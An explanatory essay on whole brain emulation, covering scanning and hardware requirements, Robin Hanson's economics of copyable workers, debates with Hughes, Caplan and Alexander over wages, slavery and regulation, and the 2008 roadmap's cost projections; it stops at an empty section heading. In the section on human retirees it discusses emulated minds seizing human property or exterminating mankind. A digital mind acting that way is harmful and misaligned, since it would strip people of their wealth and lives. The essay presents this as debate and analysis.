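# Whole brain emulation as the first transformative technology, and who would control it

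## What whole brain emulation is and why a copyable worker matters

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying a particular brain into software. A laboratory would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model. If the copy were good enough, the running program would behave as that person would. Such a program is called an *emulation*, or an "upload" in older texts and an "em" in the economist Robin Hanson's work. Nobody has emulated a human brain. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, no existing model of any animal's brain has all the parts a viable emulation would need.

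Neuroscientists want emulations mainly as a research tool. Economists took an interest because an emulation of a skilled person would be a skilled worker stored as a file, which anyone with a computer could copy. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that such workers might appear before anyone learned to write an artificial intelligence of human ability, and that the economy would then change abruptly. A good deal of later writing on who might hold power over copied people starts from that article.

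The usual definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the roadmap that later technical work builds on. The roadmap distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation produces that behaviour by matching the system's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of detail.

They also define simulation and emulation formally. At each moment the brain is in some state x, receives an input I, and moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its output is a function of its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own rule F simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

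Requiring an emulation to match the original brain exactly is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The emulation then does something the original might have done. That is surely close enough for an employer, since the original wouldn't do exactly the same thing twice either.

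### The scan, the model and the computer

A brain works largely through neurons, cells that pass brief electrical pulses along their fibres. One neuron influences the next at a synapse, a junction 20 to 30 nanometres across, and some synapses transmit signals more strongly than others. A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a brain, or part of one, and the connections between them.

The human brain is usually estimated to have about 86 billion neurons, a mouse's about 70 million and a fruit fly's about 140,000. A mouse therefore has some 500 times as many as a fly, and a person some 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The human figure is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains, compared it with a study of five female brains that found a much lower average, and concluded that the data support anything from 61 to 99 billion. Using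 either end of that range instead of 86 billion would change the hardware cost of an emulation by less than a third, which is small compared with the other unknowns.

An emulation first needs a scan fine enough to show the connections between neurons. Schons estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that each point in the image must cover about 10 to 20 nanometres in every direction, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only tens of nanometres wide. Present methods reach that resolution only in dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image them. This process destroys the brain, but Hanson assumed that some people would volunteer anyway.

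A connectome shows which neurons connect, but much less about what each neuron does with the signals it receives. Electron microscopes pick up little about the types of receptor at a synapse or the channels in a cell's membrane, and these help to set how strong a connection is and how readily a neuron fires (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). So the second requirement is a model of how each component behaves.

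Nobody knows how detailed that model must be. Emulation depends on the brain having some scale below which finer detail can be ignored, as a programmer can work with ones and zeros and ignore the currents in the chip. For example, a simple rule for each synapse might stand in for all the chemistry inside it. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that if the brain has no such scale, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

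The model must also capture how the components change. A brain learns and remembers through changes in its connections and cells, called *plasticity*. Zanichelli and colleagues make full plasticity, with connections that grow and disappear, one condition for even a minimal emulation, though a model can meet this condition and still be a bad likeness.

An emulation that cannot learn could not hold a job for long. Suppose a laboratory scanned an accountant and ran a model whose neural connections stayed fixed. The model might answer any question the accountant could have answered when scanned, but it would never retain a new client's name or a change in the tax code, and it would repeat a mistake however often a colleague pointed it out. One could still use it for short errands, restarting it each time. But Hanson observed that every job differs a little from the last, and that people learn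 most jobs chiefly by watching and working with others.

The third requirement is a computer large enough to run the emulation. According to Schons, each digital neuron usually needs 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and 1 to 10 million operations a second. For the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, that comes to between 86 terabytes and 8.6 petabytes of memory, and roughly 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second to run in real time. These figures are for the simplified neurons that modellers use now. If a faithful copy needs to include more of the brain's chemistry, the totals will be higher, possibly by a lot.

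### Copying a mind without understanding it

None of the three requirements is a theory of intelligence. Hanson compares emulation to "porting" software, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can port it without knowing why it works. Similarly, someone who understood neurons and synapses well could in principle copy a mathematician's brain without knowing how it does mathematics.

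Sandberg and Bostrom also argue that emulating a brain requires far less than understanding all of it. The builders would still need some theory to tell which data matter, and some knowledge of the brain's higher functions to test whether the copy worked.

In 1994, emulation's great advantage seemed to be that nobody would have to understand the brain in order to copy it. Hanson described the rival approach as designing an intelligent program from scratch, and after nine years in AI research he thought that might be one of the hardest design problems people would ever face. AI developers have since found a way around that problem. They start with a large network of random numbers, have it predict the next piece of a text, and adjust the numbers to reduce its errors. They don't need to understand the finished network either. But a language model gets its structure from fitting an enormous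 body of text, while an emulation would get it from one person's physical brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. A true emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

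An emulation would inherit a particular person's memories, loyalties and objections, which matters for control as well as accuracy. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* counts this as a possible advantage, since people have long experience of human motives, but it also warns that those motives might not survive in so strange an environment and that humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with.

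### What software gives a worker

Whoever controls the computer running an emulation can copy the emulation, speed it up, pause it, save it, restore it from an earlier save, and delete it, a combination of powers that no employer or ruler has ever had over a human being.

Copying matters most. Producing another human surgeon takes about thirty years of upbringing, school, medical school and supervised operations, while producing another emulation of a surgeon only requires copying a file. At the file sizes worked out above, the transfer would take between about two hours and eight days over a link of 100 gigabits per second. The copy has all of the original's training, so in Hanson's words, copies are "immediately ready to become productive members of society". His later book, *The Age of Em*, extends this idea to training one emulation for a job and copying it a million times to create an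 army of workers.

Each copy needs its own computing power, so the supply of surgeons would depend on the supply of machines. A surgeon also needs hands, and Hanson expected the first emulations to do work that requires only crude contact with the world, such as mathematics or writing novels. The copies are identical only at the moment of copying, then diverge as each has its own experiences.

An emulation's speed also depends on its hardware. An emulation running a hundred times faster than a person would finish a year's work in under four days if it did not have to wait for slower colleagues or physical events. A group of advisers at that speed could spend months of their own time on a problem in a single day. Emulations could also run more slowly than people. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, describes emulations that retire by running very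 slowly, because doing so costs less.

An employer could save an emulation's state and restore it later, which has no close parallel in human work. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a hypothetical employer who saves an emulation at its most alert, starts a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is done, so the workers are never tired. Restoring an old state would also remove everything the worker had learned since, including any grievance or change of mind.

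Hanson thinks that erasing a copy only a few hours old would usually seem a small loss, like deleting a spare copy of a program. *Reason*'s reviewer replied, "Really?" Either way, an operator could dismiss a worker completely and keep a saved state in case the worker proved useful later. Because emulations would not age, a government staffed by them could keep the same officials indefinitely, and 80,000 Hours lists lasting totalitarian rule among the worst outcomes for that reason.

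These powers belong to whoever has the file, and that might be the emulation herself. An emulated lawyer who owned her own hardware could keep backups against accidents and make copies when she had too much work. A thief who took one copy could use the same technology, and Hanson warned that millions of stolen copies might be tortured into working as slaves.

### What it would mean for emulation to come first

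A *transformative technology* is one that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term developed in discussions of AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He acknowledged that this definition leaves a lot of room for judgment. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it is far from obvious what a change of that size would look like.

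One of Karnofsky's more concrete sufficient conditions for transformative AI is that AI systems could perform the tasks that account for most full-time jobs, or for more than half of the world's wages, without human help and at about the cost of hiring people. Because emulations would copy human abilities, they would come close to meeting this condition, at least for work that needs no body, if running them cost no more than employing the people they copied. As long as they cost far more, they would be a major scientific achievement with little effect on the economy.

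Emulation would be the first transformative technology only if it arrived before AI that could do the same work. Hanson's scenario depends on this order. He supposed that computers would match the brain's raw power while programmers still had no idea how to give them human intelligence. People's ability to work would then remain the largest part of the world's wealth, and copying workers would multiply what the economy was short of. If AI of human ability came first, emulations would compete with software that already did the jobs, and the large profits from scanning a good lawyer would shrink or vanish.

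The economic argument requires emulations to behave like people but not to be conscious, because a client who wants a contract drafted gets the same contract either way. Sandberg and Bostrom list filling a human job and having subjective experience as separate measures of success, and they hold that nothing up to and including the first depends on strong metaphysical assumptions. Shulman likewise expects emulations to replace people in almost any cognitive task whether or not they have mental states.

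An emulation that acted like its original would also get bored, ask for better terms and sometimes refuse to work. Hanson expected that an emulation with no connection to the outside world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He thought many people would believe that emulations had feelings because they would act as if they did. Whether an emulation is conscious greatly affects what people owe it, and so whether deleting it is closer to closing a program or to killing someone.

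Copyable workers raise three questions about power. Who would build the first emulations, given that the scanner, the software and the computers might belong to different owners? Who would control the copies: the person whose brain was scanned, the company that owns the hardware, a state, or the copies themselves? What rules would apply to a worker whom someone else can duplicate, reset to an earlier state and erase?

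## 1994 to 2016: Robin Hanson's economy of copied workers and its critics

Hanson approached the question of power through wages. In his 1994 article, he used supply and demand to analyse what would happen to a profession if anyone with enough money could add another trained member to it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he applied the same reasoning to a whole civilisation. His critics mostly accept that copying would make labour cheap, but they dispute who would own the workers and whether people who lost their wages would get anything in return.

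### From one lawyer to a labour market

In Hanson's scenario, emulation arrives before human-level AI because computers improve whether or not anyone understands intelligence. Human labour would still be scarce and expensive, so copying it would be profitable.

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who is already an emulation and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy will start with nothing except her training. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Since the copy can earn a lawyer's wage, it might find its life worth living even if it began in debt.

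A lender would finance a copy because it can already do the work, whereas a bank that lends to a law student waits years and the student may fail. The lender pays for the copy's hardware and collects from its wages. Hanson suggested that lenders could discourage default by refusing any emulation whose fellow copy had deliberately failed to repay, or by lending to the whole *copy family*, meaning all the emulations descended from one person's scan.

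Suppose, with made-up figures, that a contract lawyer earns 100,000 a year and that running an emulation costs 20,000 a year in hardware and energy. One emulated lawyer will agree to be copied as long as the copy has at least 5,000 a year left after those costs. Suppose also that clients spend a total of 100 million a year on contracts whatever the wage, so a lower wage means more lawyers have work.

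| Lawyer's wage | Lawyers employed | Left after hardware | Surplus above the copy's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 80,000 | 75,000 |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| 30,000 | about 3,300 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 25,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The first copy earns 75,000 more than it needs. Each further copy adds to the supply of legal work and lowers the wage a little, but a wage of 50,000 or even 30,000 still leaves a surplus, so someone will pay for another copy. Copying stops when the wage reaches 25,000.

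Even if the rest of the profession finds 25,000 insulting and refuses to make copies, the wage still falls, because the willing lawyer can supply the whole market. Hanson's only condition is that there be enough willing emulations that they can't conspire to keep wages high. Human lawyers who can't live on 25,000 then leave, and the profession ends up four times as large, with a great many copies of the willing lawyer among its members.

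If a second lawyer would accept 1,000 above the cost of hardware, her copies displace the first lawyer's and the wage drops to 21,000. Repeated undercutting brings pay close to a *subsistence wage*, which for an emulation just covers the hardware, energy and other services it needs to keep running. Hanson thought investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values. He did not expect emulations to become as poor as possible, since those who spent sensibly on training or rest would earn more over time and could buy more copies.

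He also listed things that would slow the process. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Identical minds might do badly in work that needs fresh ideas. In contract law, though, their uniformity could be an advantage, because every copy would share one reputation.

### A few dozen people, and the case against delay

By the same logic, Hanson wrote, "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job. This could happen if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, or if hardware were so cheap that even the first emulations ran very fast. Either way, the first few would have more experience, lower costs and a record that employers could check, and an equally talented person scanned a year later might never catch up.

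Hanson used this head start to argue against delay. If politicians held up emulation for twenty years, computers would keep improving. Copies would then be cheaper and faster when the technology arrived, giving the first few people scanned an even larger advantage. The change would also be more sudden, which he thought would raise the risk of war and social unrest. He concluded that people who worry about inequality should want to speed up the research.

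Hanson's conclusion holds if work on scanning stops during the delay while chips keep getting cheaper, but it could fail for other kinds of delay. The head start depends on how much a new scan costs compared with a new copy. If laboratories spent those twenty years making scanners cheap, they could scan thousands of people in the first month, and late arrivals would lose much less.

### Who gets the surplus

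The first copy in the example produces 75,000 a year more than she needs. If she owns herself, she keeps this surplus and lives well until other copies bring the wage down.

If she owes a lender, the split of the surplus depends on how many lenders there are. Competing lenders would bid repayments down until repayments just covered the hardware and the risk, and she would keep most of the surplus. A lender with the only available machines could demand all of it. The lender also bears the risk that the wage will fall. Suppose she has promised 50,000 a year on top of her running costs. If the wage falls below 75,000, she can't pay that and still keep her minimum. A copy who runs out of money is, in Hanson's word, "evicted", and loses its brain and body.

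If a company owns her, it takes the whole surplus, less whatever it spends to keep her working. It doesn't need her consent, so it can ignore her 5,000 minimum. If several companies had copies to sell, competition would push the price of her work down to about 20,000. But if one company had the only usable scan, and human lawyers wouldn't work for less than 100,000, it could offer 1,000 copies at just under that price and keep almost 80 million a year. A copy family that owned itself could do the same, and Hanson expected some families to centralise their decisions about copying to control prices.

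Where copiers do compete, most of the gain goes to clients, who get four times as much legal work for the same money at a wage of 25,000. Owners of things that stay scarce, such as land or energy, also gain. Total wealth rises, but people who have only their labour to sell lose, and Hanson bases his advice to governments on this.

### Taxes, shares and the argument with Hughes

Hanson expected voters to demand a ban, but he thought it would fail because some other country would develop the technology, and even under a world government people might run emulations in secret. He argued that politicians who felt they had to act would do better to tax emulations and copies and give the proceeds to those who lost out. Wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without emulations. He admitted that, counted per head, the plan would take from poor copies to pay relatively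 rich humans.

He put more hope in ownership. If ordinary people held shares in the firms that lend to emulations, the income could more than replace their wages, so he proposed letting people trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would have to trade before investors came to expect copies, because after that nobody would pay much for a claim on a human lawyer's earnings.

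Hanson also advised against treating emulations as property, segregating them or taxing them especially heavily, though he never said what level of tax would be too high. He thought such policies would threaten peace. Short people don't rise up and kill tall people, he argued, because they live among them and depend on the same institutions, whereas slaves and other segregated classes have often rebelled.

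The bioethicist James Hughes called the article a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. Hanson found the passage two years later and protested that he had forecast low wages without celebrating them. Hanson and Hughes (2007) debated this by email in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

Hughes disputed little of Hanson's economics. He objected that most people would have no reason to trust a promise that rising wealth would reach them, and that owning a few mutual funds gave him no say over the elites who controlled his political institutions. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, legal limits on copying and strong regulation to slow the change. He believed that only existing people have rights, so limiting copying wrongs nobody. Governments could also cap the working week at 50 hours, outlaw drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and require every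 emulation to spend 30 per cent of its computing time on itself.

Hanson replied that creating someone whose life is worth living is good, so if a policy that raises emulations' pay prevents vast numbers of them from existing, that counts against it. He also asked whom Hughes meant by the poor. A family of a million copies on subsistence wages is poor per head but may be very rich as a group. A retired human may have more money than any of the copies but need far more to stay alive. Hughes said he favoured moving money from rich to poor whatever they were made of, though he later conceded that how to count a copy family was "a really serious problem".

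Their most useful exchange was about enforcement. In Hanson's example, an emulation costs 1 dollar a year to run, and the law sets a minimum wage of 100 dollars a year. An emulation named John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. If he obeys the law, he pays a million dollars a year. If he fills the posts with copies of himself, he pays 10,000 dollars plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies won't report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that can run an emulation.

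Hughes agreed that this would take global governance, which he was willing to accept. He compared it to enforcing speed limits. He sped every day but had received only two tickets in ten years, because catching everyone would take far too many police. Once monitoring becomes cheap, he argued, voters can decide how strictly they want the law enforced.

Which of them is right depends largely on the price of hardware. Hanson guessed that regulation might hold pay at up to ten times its unregulated level before evasion became overwhelming. If an emulation costs a dollar a year, regulation could raise its pay to only ten dollars, which wouldn't help a human worker. In the lawyer example, though, the old wage is only four times the new one, so by Hanson's guess a government could preserve it. Regulation therefore looks much more feasible in the early years, while emulations are still expensive.

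### What *The Age of Em* adds

In the book, Hanson assumed that emulations were cheap, that nobody could edit them beyond a few small tweaks, and that markets were competitive and lightly regulated. He estimated that by the time firms had scanned about 1,000 people to compete for jobs, almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive families of copies, which he calls clans, though in a talk on the book he put the number at a few hundred. These clans would win their position mainly because employers chose the best workers among billions of people, whereas the few dozen he described in 1994 owed theirs to a head start.

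Hanson's boldest claim is that the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, might double every month if factories could make workers as well as machines. Factories can turn out machines quickly, but extra machines add little without extra people to use them.

He supported the figure in two ways. First, he cited a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in about three days. Even if the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. Second, he extrapolated from past economic growth. In Hanson's account, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold in the first transition and about 67-fold in the second, and another speedup of similar size would bring the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

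Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, called this the book's "single craziest claim". He wrote that zoning rules alone could block such growth, as could a shortage of minerals or good sites, and that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people overcame the obstacles both times.

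I think Caplan's argument is stronger. The printer figure covers only the time to copy equipment once the materials and site are in place, and someone still has to dig the mines and build the power stations. The historical pattern consists of only two jumps. Growth could still be much faster than today's, but a doubling time of one month is little more than a guess.

The book also describes how firms of copied workers would be larger, partly because one mind could do the work of many managers. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, gave the example of a company of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. The top three levels hold 21 managers, who spend much of their time meeting with each other. A single emulation running 21 times faster than the rest could replace them all.

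Speed would also concentrate emulations in a few dense cities. They would meet in virtual reality, where signal delays are more noticeable to faster minds. Hanson estimated that emulations running a thousand times faster than people, which he thought would be the typical speed, would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably.

Government could become more centralised for similar reasons. A ruler could think faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with copies of herself. Hanson expected strong central rulers to be more feasible than they are today, but he also expected shifting alliances of copy families to fight over firms and cities.

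He left the law on creating emulations fairly open, because many legal systems would lead to the same low wages. Each family of copies would borrow money and bear legal liability as a unit. Courts could consult a saved copy of a defendant to learn what the defendant had known at the time. The police could have a short-lived copy of an officer search private files, report only the crimes it found, and then end.

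### The human retirees

Ordinary humans would lose their jobs more or less all at once. They would also start out owning all the land, shares and patents from which the new economy grew, and Hanson hoped they would live on the income. If wealth doubled every month, someone with savings of 1,000 who earned the average return would have about four million after a year. Hanson said that people without assets, insurance or some sharing arrangement would starve, and recommended making such arrangements beforehand.

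The emulations would also have to let humans keep their wealth. Hanson compared humans to today's retirees, whom nobody kills for their savings, partly because a society that did so would put everyone else's property at risk. Caplan replied that emulations would live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a year would be around 40 per cent.

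That figure implies about a hundred generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 a year, and the chance would be about 18 per cent in the first year and 33 per cent over two, which are still terrible odds for the retirees. The 0.5 per cent is only Caplan's assumption, but the calculation shows how safe each generation would have to be.

Hanson did not dispute the danger. He replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the year or two he expected the era to last. In his write-up of a public debate with Hanson, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson gave emulations a 30 per cent chance of exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson commented underneath that he had meant at most 30 per cent.

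### Would the copies be slaves?

Caplan himself didn't expect a revolt, because he thought the workers would be too docile. In Hanson's book, employers choose a tiny number of people to copy, and the copies are still recognisably human, with friendships, marriages and office politics. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't choose the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics who never complain. If they did, most of the book's social detail would be wrong.

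Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan judged 80 per cent of their claims wrong. Hanson's own count from the same list was 63 per cent, and he blamed half of those judgements on Caplan's belief that emulations would be almost literally robots.

Caplan (2016) expected most emulations to be slaves in effect. He thought most people would feel little sympathy for software, so the law would not protect it. Humans would decide whose brain to copy and what conditions the copy woke up in, which could include slavery. Self-interested owners would hold back only because they usually don't know how much a worker can do, and punishing everyone for missing an impossible target would ruin their own workforce. But an owner of emulations could find out by running a few dozen copies under threat of death and recording what they achieved, then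 demand the same from all the others.

In a comment on the post, a reader named Peter McCluskey pointed out that knowing what a worker can do helps only if tasks stay much the same. An owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would see them only every three or four years as they experience time, about as often as shipowners once saw sailors on the longest voyages.

Caplan first raised the threat of pain in his review of the book, and Hanson replied that fear is a poor way to manage skilled work. Employers of the few hundred most productive people alive don't threaten them with pain, he wrote, and few would expect torture to improve their output. Caplan said this was because those people can quit. In his rejoinder, Caplan (2016) pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not leave, worked in fear of execution and built the bomb quickly. The example shows that complex work can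 get done under terror, but not that terror was the best method, and Stalin also rewarded his leading physicists with prizes and country houses.

Caplan's July post responded to *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's summary of the economics of slavery. Hanson distinguished several ways of controlling a worker. An owner may dictate every action and enforce it with pain, as on a plantation. He may leave the worker some discretion and a share of the proceeds. Or he may hold a debt and let the worker choose how to earn the repayments. Hanson thought the first arrangement suited simple work that is easy to watch. He expected most emulations to have complex jobs, for which debt would be "good enough".

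Hanson added that slaves had usually been a minority, at about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) objected that some of Hanson's historical statements were wrong. The Southern figure is too low. The 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves among some twelve million people in the slave states, or about a third.

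Hanson argues that slavery would hardly be profitable, because when wages are close to subsistence, a free worker costs an employer about as much as a slave does. In the lawyer example, the difference is 5,000 a year once the wage has fallen to 25,000. Before the first copies start to compete, however, owning her brings in up to 80,000 a year, while hiring her brings in nothing beyond the value of her work. The temptation to enslave emulations would be strongest early on, when a few companies might hold all the scans and legislatures might not yet have decided the legal status of emulations.

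Hanson's other safeguard is that laboratories would need volunteers for the first, destructive scans, and nobody would volunteer to become a slave. This protects people who can still refuse, but a volunteer can't withdraw a file that someone else already holds, and a later owner may not keep the promises that persuaded her. Hanson acknowledged that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive slave could fill every job in which slavery was profitable.

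### Alexander's worse alternative

Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, admired the book but thought the future it described was too human. Hanson allowed for small tweaks to emulated minds, and Alexander, a psychiatrist, considered how employers would use them. They could give a worker the effect of a powerful stimulant without risking heart damage, because she would have no physical heart, and restore her from a saved copy if it damaged her mind. They could also control the brain's reward centre, which produces pleasure and motivation. To him, ordinary slavery seemed less abject than a condition in which "somebody else has the control switch to your reward center".

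Workers altered in this way might never want to think about anything except their task. Alexander saw this as a step towards what he called the Ascended Economy, an idea he drew from the philosopher Nick Land. In it, automated firms make goods for other automated firms, and growth continues even though no person benefits from it.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that such workers would lose out to ordinary ones. He argued that people who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices problems a focused one misses, and that workers who neglect their colleagues often do worse. He offered Alexander as evidence, since Alexander wrote long essays while holding a demanding full-time job and was the sort of person employers would want to copy unchanged.

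That may well be true of Alexander. It is less convincing for a copy that exists for one hour to check one contract, and Hanson expected short-lived copies to do most of the work. An employer could leave the original's mind, hobbies and friendships alone and alter only the copies made for the day. Hanson's reply also depends on his assumption that nobody can change an emulation very much, which he made only for the early years.

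Alexander also doubted that emulation would come first. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had moved towards human ability in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent, so he estimated that AI was two to four centuries away. Alexander objected that surveys of AI researchers gave dates less than 50 years off, and that Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist when emulation might arrive. He added that engineers seldom copy biology, since the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings, and that researchers were still struggling to emulate a worm. AI's progress since 2016 has supported his view that emulation would not come first.

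### What copying changes without a free market

Hanson built his forecast on competitive markets because economists find them the easiest case to analyse, but some of his conclusions would hold without them. A state that owned every computer and forbade private copying would still spend less by training one excellent engineer and copying her than by training ten thousand, so most of its engineers would be copied from a few people. It would pay no wages and need no lenders. It would also depend much less on its human subjects, who could no longer halt it by refusing to work.

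The lawyer's wage falls only if there is competition, with someone free to make the next copy. A monopoly or an effective licensing system could stop the fall at any point. Hanson's argument that slavery wouldn't be profitable also depends on competition, because it works only once wages are low. Monthly growth requires still more, including land, minerals and governments that don't interfere.

The comfortable retirement of ordinary humans depends most of all on secure property. Their wealth would consist of legal claims on an economy run by emulations, and emulated clerks and judges would have to honour those claims. Hanson thought they would, because the same laws would protect their own savings. But an emulation owned by a company would have no savings to protect. If Caplan was right that most would be slaves, the retirees would have to rely on the slaves' docility instead.

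## 2008 to 2014: Which part of the technology arrives last, and who gains from it

Copies of Hanson's lawyer can take over a profession only if each costs less to run than it earns. Whether the first emulation would meet that condition depends on which requirement is met last: the scan, the model of the neurons or the computer. Between 2008 and 2014, researchers connected with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute worked through the possible orders and came to think that the order would largely determine how much warning the world got and how many emulations the first developer could run.

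### The 2008 roadmap

The institute invited neuroscientists, microscopy specialists and computer scientists to a two-day workshop in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom based their roadmap on it. Nobody knew how much detail an emulation needs, so the roadmap lists eleven levels of detail. A level 1 model represents the brain as a set of abstract modules, and a level 11 model simulates quantum interactions inside molecules. In an informal poll, most attendees thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two hoped that a less detailed level would be enough. Two others suspected that the first emulations would need some elements of level 8 or 9, although mature ones could run mostly at level 4 or 5.

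Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what emulating a human brain in real time would require at each level, and projected when a million dollars would buy enough processing. The processing that a dollar buys rises tenfold every 6.4 years in their trend for ordinary computers, and every 3.7 years in their trend for supercomputers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory, in terabytes | Operations a second | Year on the ordinary trend | Year on the supercomputer trend |
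|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires and the state of each connection | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of signalling and metabolic chemicals | 1 million | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8 | Also proteins, gene activity and how proteins combine | 100 million | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
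| 10 | Every molecule | 310 trillion | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

The processing estimate for level 5 assumes that the brain's neurons are divided into 10^15 short compartments, each updated 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update. Level 5 needs only a quarter more memory than level 4 but 10,000 times the processing, which delays the date by 14 years on one trend and 26 on the other. A budget of a billion dollars brings every date forward by 11 or 19 years, depending on the trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

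The supercomputer dates look seven or eight years too early. They start from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that passed 10^15 operations a second in 2008. The roadmap's appendix puts Roadrunner's cost at about 100 million dollars, not one million. At the appendix's prices, a million dollars would buy a level 4 machine in about 2026 and a level 5 machine in about 2041.

Actual prices have landed between the two trends. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the low precision used for AI and has sold for roughly 30,000 dollars. A million dollars therefore buys about 3 × 10^16 operations a second, not counting the rest of the machine. That is more than ten times what the ordinary trend predicts for 2026 and about a twenty-fifth of what the corrected supercomputer trend predicts. At the higher precision used for supercomputer rankings, the chip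 is over ten times slower, and the ordinary trend is almost exactly right.

### One emulation or a hundred thousand

A developer with a billion dollars a year to spend on hardware could run one emulation if each cost a billion a year, or 100,000 if each cost $10,000 a year. A single emulation at the higher cost would be a scientific triumph but extremely expensive labor. On the roadmap's hardware trends, it would take between 18 and 32 years for the cost to fall from a billion dollars to $10,000.

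If computing were the last obstacle, the developer would face the first price. Laboratories would already know how to scan and model a brain, and would have demonstrated it on animals. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that computers could run a mouse brain 11 to 19 years before a human one, and a macaque brain 3 to 5 years before. During those years, legislators could watch emulated animals remember what the originals had learned, and rivals could order computers.

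The second price applies if computers keep getting cheaper while neuroscientists are stuck. Whoever finds the missing part of the model could then go from no emulated staff to 100,000 as fast as the files load. Rivals might own just as many computers but have no emulations to run on them. Bostrom pointed out this difference in warning time in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the book, compared emulation to picking the lock on another civilisation's store of technology, where better lockpicks produce nothing useful for years until the lock finally opens.

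If scanning came last, hardware would also be cheap, but most of the 100,000 workers would descend from a handful of scanned people, as in Hanson's 1994 scenario. Whoever ran the scanner would choose those people.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra funding to expand scanning facilities and computer centres fairly easily, but to do much less to fill gaps in neuroscience. A rich government that started late could therefore probably catch up with a rival whose lead was in microscopes or chips. If the rival's lead was a secret working theory of the synapse, the latecomer might spend a great deal and still have to wait.

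But an expensive first emulation might not stay expensive. The roadmap says that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because their builders won't yet know what they can leave out. Suppose the first one ran at level 8 and its builders then found that level 5 was enough. It would then need 100,000 times less processing, without any improvement in chips. The detailed emulation would be ideal for finding this out, because the builders could compare each simplified version with it. So even if computing power were the last part of the technology to arrive, going from one emulation to 100,000 might take only as long as those experiments.

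### Why early might be gentler than late

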